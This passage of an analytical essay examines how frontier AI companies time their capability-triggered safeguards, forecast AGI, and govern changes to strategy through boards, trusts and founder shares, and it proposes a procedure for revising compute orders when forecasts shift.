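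Anthropic did not need any rival or regulator to agree. Under its rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the revisions were small, and a company should correct a badly drafted threshold. But a promise about 2028 is worth less if the company rewrites it every few weeks. In April, Anthropic also made clear that it might pause in situations its policy does not cover, as it did in November when it held back pre-training.

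### Capability triggers still depend on speed

An if-then commitment does not mention a date, but its author still needs an opinion about how fast AI is improving. If a measured quantity doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months to build, then during that time the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the measured capability will grow eightfold in that time if it doubles every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. A company that starts work only when the capability reaches the dangerous level will have a model far beyond that level by the time the safeguard is ready. To be ready in time, it has to start when the measurement reaches one eighth of the dangerous level in the first case, or about 30% of it in the second.

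| Time from measurement to finished safeguard | Growth if the quantity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 15 months | 4.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

The 15-month row shows the effect of infrequent testing. A company that tests its models every three months may discover up to three months late that it has passed the starting point, so a 12-month safeguard in effect takes up to 15 months.

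METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that grows like this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's estimated success rate is 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months.

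The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's January figures imply about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Suppose a company wants a safeguard in place before its models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build.

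| Assumed doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon at which to start work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 9 hours |

A company that assumed a seven-month doubling time would start work on the safeguard when its models reached a 49-hour horizon. If the true doubling time was four months, the models would reach 160 hours about seven months later, five months before the safeguard was ready. Progress may also speed up during that work. If the doubling time falls from four months to two halfway through the year, the horizon grows almost 23-fold instead of eightfold. Leaders who expect a fast takeoff should therefore set their triggers lower than leaders who expect a slow one, even if they agree about today's models.

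At present, a company could not use METR's measure to establish that it had reached either of the two higher starting points. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 9-hour starting point was within the reliable range, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed it in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. A company relying on this measure would need longer tasks, or would have to start work before the measurement became unreliable.

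The 50 per cent level may not suit every danger either. An attacker who can try ten times, with a one in ten chance each time, will succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. A model could therefore be dangerous on tasks well beyond its 50 per cent horizon. A hospital, by contrast, would want a success rate far higher than 50 per cent before relying on a model. Results on METR's tasks are also weak evidence of what a model can do in biology, so a company needs a separate measure for each danger it has promised to guard against.

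OpenAI's cybersecurity levels show how a measured capability can trigger a commitment too late. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. It classified Astra as "Critical" about seven months later, on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for the High level before starting on a Critical-level safeguard that took 12 months to build, the safeguard would have been about five months late.

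A company can start earlier or build faster. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the lead time from 12 months to four would raise the starting point in the example from 20 hours to 80. The company could then wait eight months longer before starting, learn more about the danger and avoid paying for a safeguard it turns out not to need. It could also design the safeguard at a low trigger and buy the expensive equipment at a higher one.

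### A threshold with a forecast attached

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) already combines measured capabilities with forecasts. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.

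The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts. A company has to justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The tier determines which safeguards a model needs, and the estimate helps the company decide when to start building them.

Suppose a company estimates a 10 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within six months, 40 per cent within a year and 70 per cent within 18 months. If the necessary safeguard takes a year to build and the company starts today, there is a 40 per cent chance that the safeguard will be late. To keep that chance to 10 per cent, the company should have started six months ago. This calculation doesn't require a view on AGI, and a leader who expects it in 2028 could agree on all three figures with one who expects it in 2040, since both have seen the same test results.

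The company still makes the estimate itself, and could name a late date to delay the expense. The duty to estimate also does not set a date by which work must begin. But a forecast about the next tier can be checked much sooner than one about AGI. If a company predicts that its models will reach the next tier in 12 to 18 months and they reach it in seven, the EU's AI Office can ask why and press the company to start on the next safeguard sooner.

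## Who should be able to set and change the strategy?

The EU's code leaves each company to forecast its own progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI judge for themselves when most of their promises apply. If nobody can change a company's plan, the company will go on paying for data centres meant for AGI in 2028 even after its own researchers have moved their forecast to 2034. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a plan that the chief executive can change alone. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at an AI company can say no when its mission and its commercial interests collide, and the answer depends on which decision they want to block.

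### Choosing directors and stopping a release

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, this legal form makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 the company therefore created the trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which lets them fill the other three seats.

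The trust elects directors, but the company's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. To stop a release or a data-centre order, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote against him, or replace them with directors who would.

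The trustees can take months to replace a director. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a director appointed by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The trust had appointed three of the six remaining directors, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others if he sided against them. Anthropic also has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees then have time to lobby the board, but they cannot veto the action.

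According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own special class of shares, vote with them. The founders' share has no expiry date. It lapses only after their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days and another 450 days have passed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If five of the seven left at the start of 2027, the share would last until about the middle of 2028, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 should assume that the founders will still have this power when it arrives.

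OpenAI has a more direct check. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee has no such power over compute orders. The Foundation is not very separate from the company, since nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began.

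At Meta and Alphabet, the founders have enough votes to decide most questions. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, so he could vote out directors who blocked his plans. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but neither is Alphabet's chief executive. A change to Meta's shares meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control was challenged in a Delaware court in late October 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

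| Who | Power over directors | Power to stop a release | Power to stop a compute order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes four of seven | Only through those directors | Only through those directors |
| Anthropic's board | Chooses the chief executive | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, by majority vote |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors |
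| Zuckerberg at Meta | Holds most of the votes | Yes, as chief executive | Yes, as chief executive |
| Page and Brin at Alphabet | Together hold most of the votes | Only through the directors | Only through the directors |

Apart from the boards, only OpenAI has a body whose job includes stopping a release against the chief executive's wishes. None of these companies has a similar body for purchases, although purchases are the decisions that depend most on when AGI is expected and are hardest to undo.

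### What happened when a board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that then controlled the business, and it had the legal right to dismiss him. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

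People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, while Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that found a breakdown in trust. Whatever the reason, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the staff work for his replacement. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable. If they had left, the board would still have controlled the company's models and contracts but would have had hardly anyone to run them.

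What happened at OpenAI doesn't show that boards are powerless. Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do, and OpenAI's directors gave only a vague reason for it. Fewer employees would probably threaten to resign over a three-month delay to one model than did at OpenAI, especially if the board could point to a failed safety test and a rule that everyone had accepted beforehand. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive may tolerate many small mistakes because none seems to justify a crisis.

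Directors can also have too much protection. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, and were very hard to remove. After one dispute, several American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. An unaccountable board might cancel a sound data-centre order because of a poor forecast. A power to delay a decision for a fixed period is safer than an unlimited veto, because a mistaken delay ends by itself.

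If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust by voting, so they would not need to threaten to resign. This makes a sudden collapse like the one at OpenAI less likely. It also means the trust is weakest when the people building the models agree with one another, and people who join an AI company tend to agree with its leaders about when AGI will come.

### What a listing changes

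Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. It published a version on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Investors could then read much more about the company's obligations than it had previously disclosed, but they got few votes to act on that information.

The prospectus shows how quickly the company's commitments had grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Its agreements with SpaceX's AI business were worth up to $120.5 billion, up from $45 billion in the earlier deal, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts together give a roughly 40 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2036, when the Amazon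 contract ends.

Anthropic also warned investors that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities even if the share price suffered, NDTV Profit reports. According to CBS News, it listed the risk that AI-built models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain that a delay surprised them, but they do not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Mowshowitz found that the company would not act alone on Amodei's plan to pace the frontier, except by admitting outside evaluators.

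The listing gave the founders more formal control. According to Legal 500, the first draft of the prospectus had no founders' share, and control rested with the trust. A later draft added the share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The share keeps this percentage however many new shares Anthropic sells, so outside investors cannot gain a majority by buying more. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

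Investors can still influence the company by selling. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to value its shares less. A lower share price makes raising money for compute more expensive and employees who own shares poorer. In a dispute like OpenAI's, staff with listed shares would see each day how much the board's decision was costing them. A listing can therefore make it harder to delay for safety, even though outside shareholders cannot vote against the delay.

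OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that it had not decided when to list, and SmartAsset cites reports that Altman thought a listing before 2027 unlikely. OpenAI said some strategic moves might be easier as a private company. That may be true of a long delay, since there would be no share price to fall. But from 2026 to 2030 it reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in, or about $56 billion a year. Whoever provides that money can ask for a say in the strategy without any shareholder vote.

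### Do outside checks reach strategy?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let in embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. These evaluators can see a dangerous result before the public does and notice when a safeguard is behind schedule. Their work mainly concerns safety procedures, and a pledge to let them in does not give them the power to stop anything. If they also saw the company's forecasts and compute orders, they could help with strategy by telling the board whether the company's safeguards would be ready for the models it was paying to build.

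Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could discuss strategy, since directors can ask about anything. An auditor can check only whether a company followed its rules, and the rules may not address how much compute to order. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

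State law goes further on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Both laws apply to safety procedures, so neither would require a company to explain why it had doubled its compute orders, even if the reason was that its chief executive now expected AGI two years sooner.

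### A procedure for changing the plan

A company could make its strategy both changeable and credible by deciding in advance how to change it. The board could adopt all five parts of the procedure below without new legislation.

The company should define AGI and write down a probability distribution for when it will arrive, rather than a single year. It should use that same distribution for every decision, though different decisions may depend on different parts of it. Without a shared written forecast, a chief executive could cite 2028 when raising money and 2034 when asking to postpone a safeguard.

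Someone who does not report to the chief executive should supply a second forecast. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could hire the forecaster, and at OpenAI, the Foundation could. The forecaster should write the forecast before seeing the chief executive's and receive the same fee whatever they predict. Forecasters outside the company have their own biases, but they don't need to justify the company's share price. If the two forecasts differ greatly, the board should ask what result in the next six months would show which forecast was closer.

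The board should record its forecasts and its reasons for agreeing to each large decision that the company cannot easily reverse. It will also need this record later to judge the decision fairly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, wanted to know how much of Anthropic's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract, how much was under construction, when it would have power, and what a late project would cost. A board should have those answers before it agrees to buy computing capacity. It should also write down what evidence would lead it to stop buying, because people can easily explain away bad news about a purchase they have already made.

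Reviews should take place every three months, with extra ones after certain events. Regular reviews prevent a chief executive from raising the subject only when the news is good. Three months is short enough to matter if capabilities double every four months. The extra reviews might follow a serious incident, a model reaching a new danger level, demand falling outside the recorded range, or the independent median moving by more than a year. A review should not have to end in a change, since forecasts such as Kokotajlo's can move later and then partly back within months.

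Finally, it should be easier for the company to strengthen a commitment than to weaken one. The chief executive could add a safeguard or pause a training run immediately. To weaken a commitment, the company would need approval from a majority of the directors whom the trust or Foundation had chosen independently of management, and would have to publish its reasons 30 days before the change. California's law gives a company until 30 days after a change to explain it, and by then the company may already have released a model under the weaker rule. Companies will argue about what counts as weakening. If a change strengthens some commitments and weakens others, as when Anthropic replaced firm promises with more reporting, the board should treat it as a weakening.

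This last part only partly solves the governance problem, because a determined company can publish bad reasons. But outsiders would at least have time to object, and employees would know before the change whether the promise that had attracted them still applied.

### A median that moves from 2028 to 2034

Suppose that in 2026 a company orders $200 billion of compute, at $40 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. It must pay for the first three years, $120 billion in total, but can cancel the last two, worth $80 billion, for a fee of $8 billion. In 2027 the independent forecaster's median date for AGI moves from 2028 to 2034, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 falls from 50 to 20 per cent, which triggers a review.

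The directors should first check that the forecaster has not changed the definition, and ask whether other forecasters have moved in the same direction. If the change is real, they should ignore the $120 billion, since no decision can recover it, and look at the part they can still cancel. Suppose the capacity for 2030 and 2031 would be worth $130 billion to the company if very large demand has arrived by then, and $40 billion if it has not. If the chance of that demand is p, the expected gain from keeping the order, in billions of dollars, is

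130p + 40(1 − p) − 80 = 90p − 40

Cancelling costs 8, so the company should keep the order if p is above about 36 per cent.

| Chance of very large demand by 2030 | Expected result of keeping the order | Result of cancelling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Gain of $14 billion | Loss of $8 billion | Keep |
| 45 per cent | Gain of $0.5 billion | Loss of $8 billion | Keep |
| 25 per cent | Loss of $17.5 billion | Loss of $8 billion | Cancel |

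The board can now check the company's 2026 record of why it placed the order. Without that record, each director would remember the reason that suited their present view. If the board had expected very large demand only because it expected AGI in 2028, p might fall from 60 to 25 per cent, and it should cancel the order. If it ordered mostly to serve existing customers, whose use was still growing as planned, p might fall only to 45 per cent, and it should keep the order even though its AGI date has moved by six years.

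The directors should also allow for the cost of buying back capacity later. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German site finanzen.net, Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts. If the company in the example could negotiate a later cancellation deadline, it might do well to pay for one and decide after two or three more reviews.

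The new date should affect safety plans less. A 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 still justifies cheap precautions, such as an emergency plan that is worth its cost if the chance is at least 4 per cent. The company should start each safeguard according to when it expects the next dangerous capability, and that date may not have changed. A later AGI date is no reason to drop an if-then commitment. It also has no bearing on whether the model now awaiting release is safe.

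Research should change gradually. If the company has 100 safety researchers, with 50 on work that helps only if AGI comes early, the simple model with diminishing returns would now give about 20 for that work. The company could move ten researchers at each quarterly review, starting with those whose projects were ending. If the median returned to 2029 after the first review, 40 researchers would still be doing that work.

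The company should then record what it changed and why. If it cancelled $80 billion of orders, it would probably have to tell investors, and it could not keep raising money by citing the 2028 date. If it also wanted to postpone a promised safeguard, it would have to defend that separately in public.

### Objections

This procedure need not be too slow for a fast-moving industry, as a chief executive might fear. If a model seemed dangerous, the chief executive could stop the training run at once, and would need approval only to weaken the rules afterwards. Someone selling scarce chips may not wait for a board meeting, so the board could approve a range of purchases in advance, say up to $20 billion in a quarter, with a minimum right to cancel. A larger order will bind the company for years, which justifies two weeks of questions. The company would sometimes miss a good deal because of the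 delay, but it should accept this if a bad deal could ruin it.

Publishing forecasts could also help rivals and, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, lead closely matched companies to cut their precautions. The full record should therefore go only to the directors, the trust or Foundation, and embedded evaluators who have agreed to keep it confidential. The public would get the reasons for weakened commitments at once and the old forecasts after two years, when rivals could learn little from them but anyone could still score them. Some of these reasons will reveal sensitive information. A company that weakens a rule because a competitor has caught up, for example, would probably have to disclose that the competitor has caught up. That seems worth accepting, since otherwise a company could excuse any change by citing "competition".

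The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Directors don't need technical knowledge to notice that a chief executive has used two different dates, or that demand is half of what he forecast, but they do need it to tell whether a test was too weak to find a dangerous capability. Embedded evaluators could advise them, but if the evaluators and the company's engineers disagreed, the directors would still have to decide who was right. At least one director on the committee should therefore have worked on AI safety, and the committee should have a small staff who answer to it alone.

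Even a well-informed board cannot enforce the procedure against someone who can replace the board. Anthropic's founders and employees could probably overrule the trust together. Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders on his own, so the procedure would bind him only as far as he let it. He could make the procedure more credible by publicly promising that any director who voted against a purchase or a release could finish their term, because shareholders and staff would then see if he broke his word.
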